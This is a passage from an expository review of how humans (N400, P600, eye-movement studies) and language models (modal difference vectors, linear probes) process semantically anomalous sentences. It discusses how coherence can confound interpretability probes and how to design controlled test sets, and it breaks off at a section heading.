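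In a 1980 study, William Marslen-Wilson and Lorraine Tyler measured how quickly people pressed a button on hearing a target word in normal prose, in grammatical but meaningless prose, and in scrambled prose. Listeners were fastest in normal prose and slowest in scrambled prose. In a normal sentence, they recognised a word after about 200 milliseconds on average, often before the speaker had finished it. Critics have objected that tasks like this interrupt ordinary listening and may encourage special strategies.

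Engineers used the same control to test equipment. Mack and Gold (1985), in *The Intelligibility of Non-Vocoded and Vocoded Semantically Anomalous Sentences*, studied a vocoder, a device that encodes speech and rebuilds it from the code. In the standard test, listeners chose between two words such as "caught" and "taught", which made guessing easy. Mack and Gold wanted a harder test in which listeners still couldn't rely on meaning, so they put randomly chosen nouns, adjectives and verbs into a fixed sentence structure. They made 57 sentences, such as "A paper nature seeks the cool master", and used no content word twice.

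The 28 listeners did well when the vocoder worked without noise and badly when noise entered its spectrum analyser, a pattern that closely matched the results of the standard test. Only about 60% of the errors were mistakes about sounds. The rest involved grammar or meaning, such as writing "cautious" for "careful", so listeners were still processing the meanings of individual words in sentences that had no overall meaning. Mack and Gold also stress that their test measured memory as well as hearing, since people had to hold six or seven unrelated words in mind. An anomalous sentence can therefore make the task harder by taxing memory, as well as by removing a cue.

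Removing meaning from sentences can make people better at recognising the emotion in a speaker's voice. In *Exploring the impact of noise, language familiarity, and experimental settings*, listeners averaged 7.03 out of 12 for nonsense sentences and 6.27 for meaningful ones. They recognised fear, sadness and neutral speech better in nonsense. The meaning of the words may have distracted them from the tone of voice. A probe for emotional tone could behave the same way, so its score may rise on nonsense even if the probe depends partly on coherence.

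### A brain response that grows with the anomaly

Electrodes on the scalp can record small voltage changes produced by the brain. Researchers average the recordings over many words of the same kind to get an event-related potential, the typical voltage change after such a word. Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, used this method while people read 160 seven-word sentences at one word per second. A random quarter of the sentences ended in a word that didn't fit. One group of readers saw moderate misfits, such as "He took a sip from the waterfall", and another saw strong ones, such as "He took a sip from the transmitter".

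Both kinds of ending produced a negative wave that began about 250 milliseconds after the word appeared and peaked at about 400, which is why researchers call it the N400. All 12 readers of the strong misfits showed it. The wave was substantially larger for strong misfits than for moderate ones but peaked at almost the same time for both (391 and 397 milliseconds).

Ratings of the same endings differed much less. On a scale from 1 (expected) to 7 (totally unexpected), normal endings averaged 1.39, moderate misfits 6.28 and strong misfits 6.96. The raters had almost no room to rate a transmitter as odder than a waterfall. The likelihood ratings of Hu and colleagues had a similar limit at the bottom of their scale. A probe may respond differently to two anomalies even if people rate them alike.

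To check whether the N400 was a general response to surprise, Kutas and Hillyard gave a third group sensible sentences in which a quarter of the final words appeared in letters about three times the normal height. These words produced a series of positive waves, the last at about 560 milliseconds, but no N400.

A follow-up study varied the two oddities independently, so a final word could be senseless, oversized, both or neither. Kutas and Hillyard measured each effect as the area between two voltage curves, in microvolt-milliseconds.

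| Effect | Measured in | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Senseless minus sensible | Normal letters | −1213 |
| Senseless minus sensible | Large letters | −955 |
| Large minus normal letters | Sensible endings | 753 |
| Large minus normal letters | Senseless endings | 794 |

Each oddity had roughly the same effect whether or not the other was present. A probe experiment can cross meaninglessness and unfamiliarity in the same way, using rare real words for the unfamiliar but sensible case.

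Grammatical errors produce a different brain response from semantic anomalies. Kutas and Hillyard (1983), in *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies*, inserted both into prose passages. The senseless words produced a large N400, while the grammatical errors produced smaller, less consistent waves with a different distribution over the scalp. Later research linked grammatical errors to the P600, a positive wave that peaks around 600 milliseconds or later. *Brain potentials elicited by prose-embedded linguistic anomalies* also found distinct responses to the two kinds of anomaly.

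The response also depends on the type of word. In *Influences of semantic and syntactic context on open- and closed-class words*, Van Petten and Kutas compared meaningful sentences with sentences that had only grammatical structure. Both kinds of sentence reduced the N400 for function words such as "the" and "of", and the reduction was about the same at every position. Grammar had less effect on content words. The function words in a meaningless but grammatical sentence therefore still fit their context, and a probe that averages over all tokens mixes them with the anomalous ones.

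### Impossible events disrupt reading sooner

Eye movements show when a reader first has trouble. In *The Effect of Plausibility on Eye Movements in Reading*, Rayner, Warren and colleagues used sentences about someone using a tool. In one set, a man used a knife to chop carrots, an axe to chop carrots, or a pump to inflate carrots. The critical word, "carrots", was the same in all three, so its length and frequency couldn't explain any difference in eye movements.

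The anomalous version disrupted reading as soon as people reached "carrots", but the merely implausible version had its effect considerably later. In 2007, Tessa Warren and Kerry McConnell compared impossible events with possible but very unlikely ones, and the impossible events again disrupted reading sooner.

Where and when a researcher measures therefore affects which anomalies produce a response. In people, a measurement at the critical word might detect the inflated carrots but miss the axe. Researchers using a probe must similarly choose whether to read the activations at the anomalous word or at the full stop, and a null result at one position doesn't rule out an effect at the other. The timing doesn't settle whether impossibility is a separate kind of problem, since impossible events may just be more implausible than the others.

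### False, meaningless and merely unexpected

A truth probe must distinguish false sentences from true ones, and ideally from meaningless ones too. In 2004, researchers in Nijmegen compared all three by recording brain potentials from 30 Dutch people as they read sentences such as "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded", or versions with "white" or "sour" in place of "yellow". Dutch people know that their trains are yellow, so they know the "white" version is false. A train can't be sour in the ordinary sense of the word, so the "sour" version violates a restriction the adjective places on its subject.

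Both "white" and "sour" produced a clear N400. The two effects began at about the same time and had the same distribution over the scalp, and the one for "sour" was only slightly larger. The researchers concluded that readers don't first work out what a sentence means and then check it against the world. Consistent with this, brain imaging showed that both words increased activity in the same part of the left frontal lobe.

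The rhythms in the voltage recordings did differ between the two words. Fast gamma-band rhythms increased only after "white", and slower theta-band rhythms increased more after "sour". The recordings therefore contained information about the kind of anomaly, which the N400 barely reflected. A linear probe similarly reduces a model's complex activations to one number. If it gives sentences about white trains and sour trains the same score, the model may still distinguish falsehood from nonsense elsewhere in its activations.

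The original study used different critical words across conditions, so some of the differences between conditions could have come from the words "white" and "sour" themselves. Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016) kept the critical word identical across conditions, and their results agreed with those of the original study.

A true sentence can produce a larger N400 than a false one. The "yellow" example cannot show this, because "yellow" makes the sentence true and is also the word a Dutch reader expects. Negation can separate truth from expectation. In a 1983 experiment, people read statements such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird". The N400 depended on whether the category went with the subject, not on whether the statement was true. "Tree" produced a larger response in the true statement "A robin is not a tree" than "bird" did in the false statement "A robin is not a bird".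 Marks and Tegmark's likelihood probe failed in a similar way on negated statements.

Association between words affects readers even when the sentence makes no sense. An unexpected word produces a smaller N400 if it is related in meaning to the expected one, as "drink" is to "eat". In *An Electrophysiological Probe of Incidental Semantic Association*, Kutas and Hillyard found the same effect in isolated pairs of words, where there is no sentence to understand.

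Associations between words don't fully explain why people have an advantage in processing plausible sentences. In one series of behavioural experiments, the advantage disappeared when the researchers disrupted the syntax but kept the related words, and it survived when they removed the associations between words. Researchers can use both manipulations to test a probe.

### Who did what to whom

Reversing the roles in a sentence makes it absurd without changing which words go together. Kim and Osterhout (2005), in *The independence of combinatory semantic processing*, studied sentences that began like "The hearty meal was devouring …". Grammatically, the meal is doing the devouring, but a meal is much more likely to be devoured. The nonsensical verb produced a P600, which researchers had associated with grammatical errors, instead of the N400 expected from earlier results.

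Kim and Osterhout then used inanimate subjects that were not food, as in "The dusty tabletops were devouring …", and these did produce an N400. In linguistic terms, the meal and the tabletops violate the same restriction, since "devour" needs an animate subject. The responses differed because readers could find a sensible relation between the meal and the verb.

A sentence meaning "The javelin threw the athletes" produced a larger P600 in Dutch readers than one meaning "The javelin was thrown by the athletes", but not a larger N400, even though javelins can't throw anyone. *A Neurocomputational Model of the N400 and the P600 in Language Processing* (2016) cites this as one of several results that surprised the field.

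A coherence control made only of role reversals could therefore miss a probe that tracks word association. Such a probe would give both javelin sentences about the same score and appear insensitive to coherence. But its score would change with the tabletops, so the test set needs anomalies of both types.

Role reversals also create a problem for grammar probes. One explanation of the P600 is that readers treat "devouring" as a mistake for "devoured", and a language model might do the same. If a grammar probe's score falls for "The meal was devouring", the cause could be the apparent typing error rather than the semantic anomaly. The tabletop version is a useful comparison because changing the verb's ending doesn't make it plausible. Kim and Sikos (2011) further investigated when implausible combinations of a verb and its arguments produce a P600. Other researchers have questioned how strong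 the evidence is that readers combine meanings independently of the grammar.

### Prediction or integration

The role reversals became important in a dispute over what the N400 measures. Kutas and Hillyard had suggested in 1980 that it might reflect a second look at a word that interrupts the reading of a sentence. Many researchers later took it to reflect integration, which means fitting a word's meaning into the sentence so far. Integration does not easily explain why "thrown" caused no extra N400 when the javelin was the thrower.

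Alternatively, the N400 may reflect how hard it is to retrieve the word's meaning from memory. Earlier words can make retrieval easier, either because the reader predicts the next word or because related words have already activated part of its meaning. "Javelin" and "athletes", in either order, make "thrown" easy to retrieve. In the 2016 model, the N400 reflects retrieval and the P600 reflects integration.

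Evidence that people predict specific words is mixed. English readers who expect "kite" also expect "a" before it, so a reader who sees "an" might show an N400 before the noun arrives. In 2018, nine laboratories repeated a well-known experiment that had found this effect. They confirmed that unexpected nouns produce a larger N400 but did not confirm the effect for articles. This weakens the case that readers predict the exact form of a word, though they could still anticipate its meaning.

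Because researchers disagree about what the N400 reflects, a probe whose score rises and falls with it could be responding to nonsense, to unexpected words or to a lack of association. Probe controls still need to include sentences that are unexpected but sensible, to help distinguish these explanations.

### A peanut in love

Context can remove an anomaly altogether. Nieuwland and Van Berkum tested this in *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006) with 60 spoken Dutch stories of six sentences each. In one, a psychotherapist counsels a yacht with emotional problems. The control version was identical except that a sailor replaced the yacht. Across the stories, the two sets of nouns had almost the same average duration and frequency.

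In recordings from 24 listeners, the first mention of an object such as the yacht produced a larger N400 than the first mention of a person. This difference was absent by the third sentence, in which the psychotherapist consoles the yacht, and also in the fifth. In the third sentence, however, the verb "consoled" produced a slightly larger N400 in stories about objects than in stories about people, a difference that was gone in the fifth. The difficulty had briefly shifted from the noun to the verb, so a researcher who measured only at the noun would have concluded that listeners adapted sooner than they did.

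Repeating "yacht" several times might have made anything the story said about it easier to process, so the second experiment changed the predicate. After a story about an amorous peanut, listeners processed "the peanut was in love" more easily than "the peanut was salted". The story had cancelled the anomaly and reversed which description was normal. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024) found a similar adaptation in language models' ratings of surprise.

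This reversal would make a strong test of a probe without changing either sentence. Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a sentence attributes an emotion to something, so "The peanut was in love" is labeled 1 and "The peanut was salted" is labeled 0. If it tracks that concept, it should score "in love" higher with or without the story. If it tracks coherence, it should score "salted" higher when the sentences stand alone and "in love" higher after the story. The test works less well for truth probes, because the story may make it true that the peanut is in love.

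Word association could still explain part of the effect. In a later story of the same type, a lucky peanut has a big smile and wins a jackpot before the listener learns that he is "elated". Those words are associated with elation regardless of the character. Other researchers have controlled for this with stories that contain the same related words but lead to a different message. If a probe's score changes as much after a control story as after the original, the change comes from the words rather than the situation the story describes.

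### Taking words and grammar apart

A Jabberwocky sentence, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, keeps its grammatical endings and function words but replaces its content words with nonwords. In brain imaging experiments, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared responses to these sentences with responses to normal sentences and two kinds of list, to separate the contributions of word meaning and grammar. The examples below are illustrative.

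| Material | Example | Word meanings | Sentence structure | Response of language areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The nurse bought a lamp | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| Word list | lamp cloud nurse seven | Yes | No | Intermediate |
| Jabberwocky sentence | The plim dorked a vash | No | Yes | Intermediate |
| Nonword list | vash plim dork trell | No | No | Lowest |

The language areas of the brain responded to both factors, which no single comparison in the table would have shown. Sentences differ from nonword lists in both factors, for example, so comparing those two alone can't show which factor produced the response.

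The four materials can separate the two simplest explanations of a probe's score. A score that depends only on grammar should be equally high for sentences and Jabberwocky sentences and equally low for both lists. A score that depends only on familiar words should be high for sentences and word lists and low for the other two. A score that depends on both would resemble the human result. However, the word list in the table has no function words, so a probe could separate it from the sentences by detecting "the" and "a". Making the lists by scrambling the sentences instead would keep these words in every condition.

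Lightly scrambled sentences keep more coherence than they seem to. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* scrambled 150 twelve-word sentences from the British National Corpus by swapping neighbouring words one, three, five or seven times. A second swap can undo the first, so the experimenters also checked how far each result was from the original.

Swapping words made the sentences less and less grammatical but did not reduce the response of the language areas. The swaps kept words that combine with each other, such as an adjective and its noun, close together. The response fell only when a different kind of scrambling moved such words far apart. Removing coherence from a probe's input therefore requires separating these words, and the number of swaps is a poor measure of that separation.

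## How language models encode anomaly

Coherence can contaminate a linear probe only if the model's activations encode it linearly. They do, at least in models with a few billion parameters. Researchers have found directions in activation space that separate ordinary events from unlikely, impossible and nonsensical ones. They computed these directions the same way as a mass-mean probe for truth.

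### Modal difference vectors

Lepori and colleagues started from the *Shades of Zero* sentences, in which someone chills a drink using ice, snow, fire or yesterday. They paired sentences from the same item that belong to different categories, such as the ice sentence and the fire sentence. They ran the two through a model separately, took the activation vector at the final full stop in one layer, and subtracted one vector from the other. The average of these differences over n pairs is a modal difference vector:

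v = (1/n) Σ (r₊ − r₋),

where r₊ comes from the more ordinary sentence and r₋ from the stranger one. ("Modal" refers to whether something could, could not or must be true.) The four categories form six pairs, so there are six vectors.

The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, μ₊ − μ₋. A modal difference vector is therefore a mass-mean probe whose labels are kinds of event. If most of the true sentences in a truth probe's training data describe ordinary events and most of the false ones describe impossible events, the probe's direction will have a large component along the probable-impossible vector, even if the model doesn't represent truth.

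Lepori and colleagues tested each vector v by taking a new pair of sentences and checking whether the more ordinary one had the larger dot product with v. This is easier than labelling single sentences, because anything the two sentences share, such as their topic, largely cancels. They picked the best layer for each vector by cross-validation on the original sentences.

In the original set, the impossible sentences all break a law of physics, and the inconceivable ones end in a misplaced abstract noun. The harder test used sentences that were strange for other reasons. One new set had biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings, and two others had lifeless things doing what only a person can do, such as a laptop buying a teacher. A vector that encoded only the abstractness of the last noun would be useless on these new sets.

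In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every pair of categories in the new sets, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat random directions and the principal components of ordinary text.

### Why sentence probability is a poor substitute

Two of the test sets contain pairs designed to mislead. In one, the nonsensical word fits the topic better than the sensible one, as when research is funded by a microscope rather than a traveler. In the other, the nonsensical sentence differs from the sensible one only in word order, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". Probability worked well on the word-order pairs but was systematically wrong on the topic pairs. The principal components showed the opposite pattern. Only the modal difference vectors were reliable on both sets.

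*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* had already found this weakness in probability by pairing possible sentences with impossible ones, such as a car getting a parking ticket from a delinquent and a car getting one from a stamp. When the impossible sentence contained a misleading related word, every model gave it the higher probability at least half the time.

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) showed in *Event knowledge in large language models* how much a sentence's probability depends on its individual words. They swapped the participants in several hundred simple sentences and compared five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, with human ratings of plausibility. For swaps that made an object the actor, such as a laptop buying a person, people's ratings of the two versions were negatively correlated (−0.29), since a very plausible purchase becomes absurd when reversed. The models'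 scores for the two versions were positively correlated (0.57 to 0.95, depending on the model and the type of sentence). Sentences made of common words stayed relatively probable after the swap.

Within a pair, the models scored the sensible version higher in 93% to 98% of cases when the swap made the event impossible. When the swap only made the event unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they did so in 74% to 84% of cases, while people did so in 95%. One explanation Kauf and colleagues consider is that people write about unlikely events more often than such events happen, because they are newsworthy, but hardly ever write about impossible ones.

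Matching true and false sentences on their total probability may therefore not be enough to control for coherence. The activations can separate the microscope from the traveler even when probability ranks them the wrong way round, so a probe trained on the matched sentences could still learn to detect anomaly.

### The change at about 2 billion parameters

The modal difference vectors did worse in the six smaller models than in the larger ones, and their results compared with probability were mixed. Probability was better at distinguishing probable events from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these smaller models have no single direction that covers both kinds of broken selectional restriction, the abstract noun and the lifeless agent.

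The threshold of 2 billion parameters is approximate. Four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and all the larger ones are much newer, so better training data may account for some of the difference. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

A direction that separates two kinds of sentence may have no effect on what the model does. As a first check, Lepori and colleagues added five times a modal difference vector to the residual stream while two of the models completed sentences. Without this change, one model continued "Someone fixed the car with a" with "hammer and a screwdriver". With the inconceivable vector added, its continuations included "smile". The unmodified model also assigned lower probability to continuations produced with the impossible vector than to those produced with the improbable vector, and the lowest to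 those produced with the inconceivable vector. But in the other model, "Someone hit the ball with a" still produced "bat" with the inconceivable vector added. They also did not test random vectors of the same length, which might make the output stranger too.

### A graded signal that resembles human judgement

The degree to which a sentence projects onto each vector helps predict how people classify the event it describes. Lepori and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the share of people who chose each category from a sentence's projections onto the probable-improbable, improbable-impossible and impossible-inconceivable vectors. They tested it on sentences not used in training. The table shows some of their examples, with vectors from Google's Gemma-2-9B. The last column comes from a regression that used only the sentence's probability.

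| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

These examples were chosen as illustrations, but the vectors also predicted human judgements better than probability did across all three sets. The 5-day case is the most interesting for probing because people split almost evenly on it and the prediction falls between those for the clear cases. A contaminated probe might therefore also respond to mildly odd sentences, though less strongly than to nonsense.

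### Where in the network anomaly appears

In the larger models, the distinctions emerge at different depths. Early layers separate inconceivable events from the rest. Later layers separate probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions emerge in the same order during training and as model size increases. Category errors may therefore affect probes at earlier layers than subtler kinds of implausibility do.

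An earlier study had found a different sort of order. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, didn't train a classifier on anomalies at all. At each layer, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the token vectors of 1,000 ordinary English sentences. The score of a new token with vector y is

G = −log p(y),

which grows as y moves away from the centre of the distribution, relative to the usual spread in that direction. They added up the scores of all the tokens in a sentence. Then they took the average difference between anomalous sentences and their normal counterparts and divided it by the standard deviation of the differences, so a gap of 1 means that anomalous sentences scored one standard deviation higher on average.

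| Kind of anomaly | Example | Where the gap appeared in RoBERTa (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word form | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | From layers 3–4 |
| Broken selectional restriction | The plane sailed through the air and laughed on the runway. | Mostly from layer 9 |
| Possible but implausible | Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime. | At no layer |

The other two models, BERT and XLNet, did not follow this pattern and showed a gap only for wrong word forms. Even in RoBERTa, one set of semantic anomalies ("The pilot amazed the airplane") produced an early gap, as grammatical errors did.

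The method seems a likelier reason than the model for the null result in the last row of the table, which appears to conflict with the later finding that activations separate probable from improbable events. RoBERTa had the information, since its own predictions favoured the typical word, such as "defendants" over "sheriffs", in 94% of the pairs. The Gaussian could miss it because an implausible sentence need not lie far from the bulk of ordinary text. Modal difference vectors can capture even a small shift between the sentences of a pair, provided it is consistent across pairs.

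Li and colleagues also found that the score mostly reflected how rare a token was in the lowest layers, and less so in higher layers. Nonwords are a bad way to test a probe on the lowest layers, since the probe may respond only to their rarity.

These differences between kinds of anomaly are much harder to see in the model's output. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* found significantly higher surprisal for semantic oddities than for grammatical errors in every model it tested, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

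### One number per sentence

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, looked for the depth at which Phi-2, a 32-layer Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, registers a semantic violation. They generated 1,520 sentences from a template, half of them normal ("The baker near the school bakes bread") and half anomalous ("… bakes sunlight"), and used a classifier at each layer to distinguish the two. Classification was reliably above chance only in layers 18 to 30, with a peak AUROC of 0.723 at layer 22.

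For each sentence, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou rescaled the activations at a layer and averaged every entry of every token's vector into a single number, which they gave to the classifier. Poor results in the early layers therefore don't show that those layers contain no linear signal, since a probe with a separate weight for each entry might find one. The 0.723 is striking because averaging all the entries amounts to using a linear probe with preset weights, and the average changed with anomaly even though those weights had not been fitted to the labels.

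Some of that movement may come from the words rather than the anomaly. If "sunlight" appears only in anomalous sentences, the classifier can use anything unusual about the word itself to identify them. Counterbalancing the objects across professions would remove this problem, but the anomaly would still always be in the last word.

The study also measured how many directions the activations spread over at each layer, using the participation ratio,

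PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one of the principal directions. If all the variation lies along one direction, PR is 1, and if it is spread equally over k directions, PR is k. Anomalous sentences spread over up to 1.9 more dimensions than normal ones in the first six layers. The two met at layer 12, and after that the anomalous sentences were slightly more compressed. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the network first explores and then settles on an interpretation, and they compare the late peak in decoding with the human N400. Both ideas are speculative, as they partly acknowledge. Layers aren't milliseconds, and a difference of 1.9 dimensions in one model has many possible causes.

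### Contradictions and paradoxes

The sentences so far are strange because they conflict with how the world works or what a verb requires. A square circle is strange because it contradicts itself, and a falsehood may not be strange at all. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studied contradictions and similar cases in Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned model. It used 85 prompts built from 17 philosophical cases, each with a standard statement, three rewordings and a coherent control. For example, the claim that one flat shape is at once perfectly square and perfectly circular had the control "A square is drawn inside a circle."

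Lee had the model label each statement as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined (an open conceptual question). Its labels matched the intended ones for 55.3% of the 85 prompts. The model overused "paradox", applying it to 58 prompts, including 8 of the 17 coherent controls.

Linear probes on the vector just before the answer separated coherent from incoherent statements more evenly. Lee kept all five versions of a case together when dividing the data, so no probe was trained on one wording of a case and tested on another. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, rose from 0.50 at the input to 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers that used only prompt length or the statement's words and letters scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

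This is decent evidence of a signal that goes beyond vocabulary, but the estimate is imprecise because, with 17 coherent statements, classifying one more correctly raises balanced accuracy by almost 3 points. Every coherent statement was also a control sentence, so anything else that sets the controls apart could help the probe. Because the prompt asked about coherence, the vector may also reflect the answer the model was about to give. A probe trained to predict that answer reached 0.92 at layer 17. A truth probe would normally run on sentences without such a question, where the signal might be weaker.

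Despite the probe's accuracy, the four labels did not form four clusters when Lee plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation. At layer 12, one direction accounted for 92.2% of the variance, but it had little to do with kinds of impossibility. It was almost perfectly correlated with the length of the vectors (r = 0.99995), and its share fell to 26.1% after Lee scaled them all to the same length.

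Lee points out that a false statement can be coherent, so falsehood and impossibility need separate tests. His prompts have no category for ordinary falsehoods such as "Zagreb is in Japan", so he can't use them to measure how far the direction he found is from a truth direction. That would require a set in which half of the coherent statements are false.

### Coherence across sentences

A sentence can make sense on its own and still not fit what came before. For example, in a story, Megan might eat a yellow pear but not a green apple, and then eat an apple "again" the next morning. The "again" is incoherent because she hadn't eaten an apple, but readers often miss this because the story has already mentioned one. Psychologists call this a coherence illusion.

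Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, found the same effect in ten language models that read such stories in Dutch. The word "apple" had higher surprisal in the incoherent story about Megan than in coherent stories, but lower surprisal than in a story that mentioned only pears. In a Dutch version of GPT-2, the activations for the illusory story were also closer to those for a coherent story in which both fruits were apples.

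A linear probe on the last layer sorted the stories into the four combinations of fruit with 71.88% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of its errors confused coherent stories with illusory ones. The accuracy is probably somewhat inflated, because the test set had only about 30 stories and Takmaz and colleagues reported the result from the training stage that did best on it.

Word repetition could explain much of this. The illusory story and the coherent ones all mention an apple before Megan eats one "again", and the story about pears does not. The researchers switched off 25 attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier words. Surprisal changed in the apple stories but stayed about the same in the pear story. The researchers suggest that the heads track the link that "again" requires, whether real or illusory, but heads that only detect an earlier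 "apple" would give the same result. A probe may therefore appear to respond to coherence across a passage when it is responding to repeated words.

### One direction or several

If anomaly were a single scale inside the model, the averages for the four kinds of event would lie along one line. The step from probable to improbable would then point the same way as the step from impossible to inconceivable, and one projection would place any sentence on that scale.

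Lepori and colleagues found evidence that the three projections don't all measure a single quantity. When they removed any one projection from their regression, it became significantly worse at predicting how people sorted events into the four categories. That isn't conclusive, because three noisy measurements of a single quantity can also predict better than two, and the vectors could come from different layers. But the projections also correlated with different human ratings. The probable-improbable projection correlated with how likely people thought an event was. The impossible-inconceivable projection correlated with how easily they could picture the sentence, and whether it brought physical objects or places to mind. The improbable-impossible projection, which lies between those two, correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, making sense and grammaticality.

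The probes that Kauf and colleagues trained on their swapped sentences suggest that the directions overlap. A probe trained on impossible events, such as the laptop's purchase, lost accuracy on merely unlikely ones, such as the boy tutoring the nanny. They took this as a sign that models represent selectional restrictions separately. However, a probe trained on the unlikely events did about equally well on both kinds, which it couldn't have done if the two had nothing in common. One explanation is that the impossible sentences contain a strong signal for a lifeless agent and a weaker one for implausibility. A probe trained on them would rely mainly on the first signal, which wouldn't help it detect unlikely events like the boy tutoring the nanny.

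The same experiment shows that an anomaly direction can depend on superficial features such as word order. Probes trained on active sentences fell below chance on passive ones in the early layers. A person in first position usually means that the event is plausible in an active sentence, but implausible in a passive one such as "The teacher was bought by the laptop." Training on both forms solved the problem.

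Searches for individual components that respond to violations have been less successful. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation vector with a few active features from a large learned set. In six models, they picked the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, across 13 grammatical phenomena, and set them to zero. If these features detect violations, removing them should make the ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of the grammatical ones.

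Only one phenomenon in one model, the smallest GPT-2, met all three conditions with statistical significance, and no feature served all 13 phenomena. The others usually failed because removing the features also changed the log-probability of the good sentences. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removal raised the log-probability of the bad sentences by 0.26 and that of the good ones by 0.23. For selectional restrictions, the increases were 0.43 and 0.22. Hardy and Padó conclude that these features often encode general fluency. This makes grammar harder to isolate, but it doesn't contradict the findings on modal difference vectors, because a direction can combine many features that are unselective on their own.

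The evidence therefore favours several overlapping directions over a single one, though most of it comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. An anomaly signal in the activations need not affect a probe much. Li and Kim's grammar probes lost only about one percentage point on implausible sentences. But a truth probe that is perpendicular to the probable-impossible vector could still respond to category errors or inanimate agents, and testing it only with the fire example would not reveal this.

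## Measuring how a probe responds to anomaly

A cooling probe may respond to category errors but not to impossible instruments, or to neither. A researcher can test this by using a trained probe to score sentences from each level of the substitution scale. At each level, the researcher measures the gap between the scores of cooling and heating sentences, and how far both sets of scores shift in the same direction.

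### Fixing the probe first

The researcher trains the probe on its usual data and fixes everything that affects a score (the layer, token position, direction and threshold) before testing it on anomalous sentences. Otherwise, the researcher could easily choose whichever layer makes the probe look good. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a separate probe for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to detect conflicts between a text and the model's own knowledge, then applied the probes to a new task. In one comparison, the probe for layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.98, while the one for layer 22 had 0.53.

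The researcher can choose the layers in advance, as Lu (2026) did in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* by averaging over all layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. Alternatively, the researcher can use cross-validation on the original data, which means dividing the data into parts called folds, training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each fold. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a second round of cross-validation within the training folds to set the penalty on large weights, so the test data don't affect the penalty.

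The wording of the training sentences matters too. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built 36 directions meant to show whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, using the same tasks but a different pair of framings for each. Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different framings, the similarity was only 0.37, and adding more tasks in the same framing would not have raised it. A cooling probe therefore needs training sentences with several verbs and sentence patterns. Otherwise it may detect only the word "chilled", and changing the instrument would not reveal that.

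### A crossed test set

In a crossed design, every value of the concept appears at every level of coherence. With two verbs and seven kinds of instrument, each item has 14 sentences.

In Lu's experiment, four models answered questions about mathematics and films and then judged their own answers. Correct answers are usually also the ones the model endorses, so a probe for correctness might track endorsement instead, and a test that doesn't separate the two can miss this. Correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses make it possible to separate them. Lu trained mass-mean probes on one subject, using only the correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that ordering.

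The researcher should compare sentences within each item by subtracting the score of "Someone chilled a drink using ice" from that of "Someone chilled a drink using fire", then average the differences over items. When every item appears at every level, pairing leaves the average change the same but makes the estimate more precise, because the effect of the shared topic cancels out.

Li and Kim check their grammar probes by also fitting and testing probes at the word just before the error, where the grammatical and ungrammatical versions don't yet differ in grammaticality. Accuracy there differed from that of probes with shuffled labels by −2.62 to +1.65 percentage points, so they required a difference of at least 5 points before calling a probe successful. The cooling sentences allow a stricter check. Most current models process text from left to right, so the activations at "using" can't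 depend on the instrument that follows. If the score at that position changes with the instrument, the code has a mistake.

### Keeping all versions of an item together

If the test items also supply training sentences, all 14 versions of an item must go into the same fold. Yen's training data came in pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one text in the training set and its twin in the test set, and the probe then tended to give the test text its twin's label. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 0.56.

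Leakage can also inflate a probe's score. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), ungrouped folds gave AUROCs close to 1 even on control comparisons designed to contain no useful information, because duplicate activation vectors were in both the training and test sets. Grouping the duplicates removed this leak. Grouping sometimes makes little difference, as in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), where grouped and ungrouped results agreed to within 0.003 AUROC for all five models, but a researcher can't know that without running the grouped version.

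Templates shared between training and test folds can leak information, just as shared pairs can. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) avoids this by keeping all sentences with the same context in one fold, whichever person they describe.

### Retention and drift

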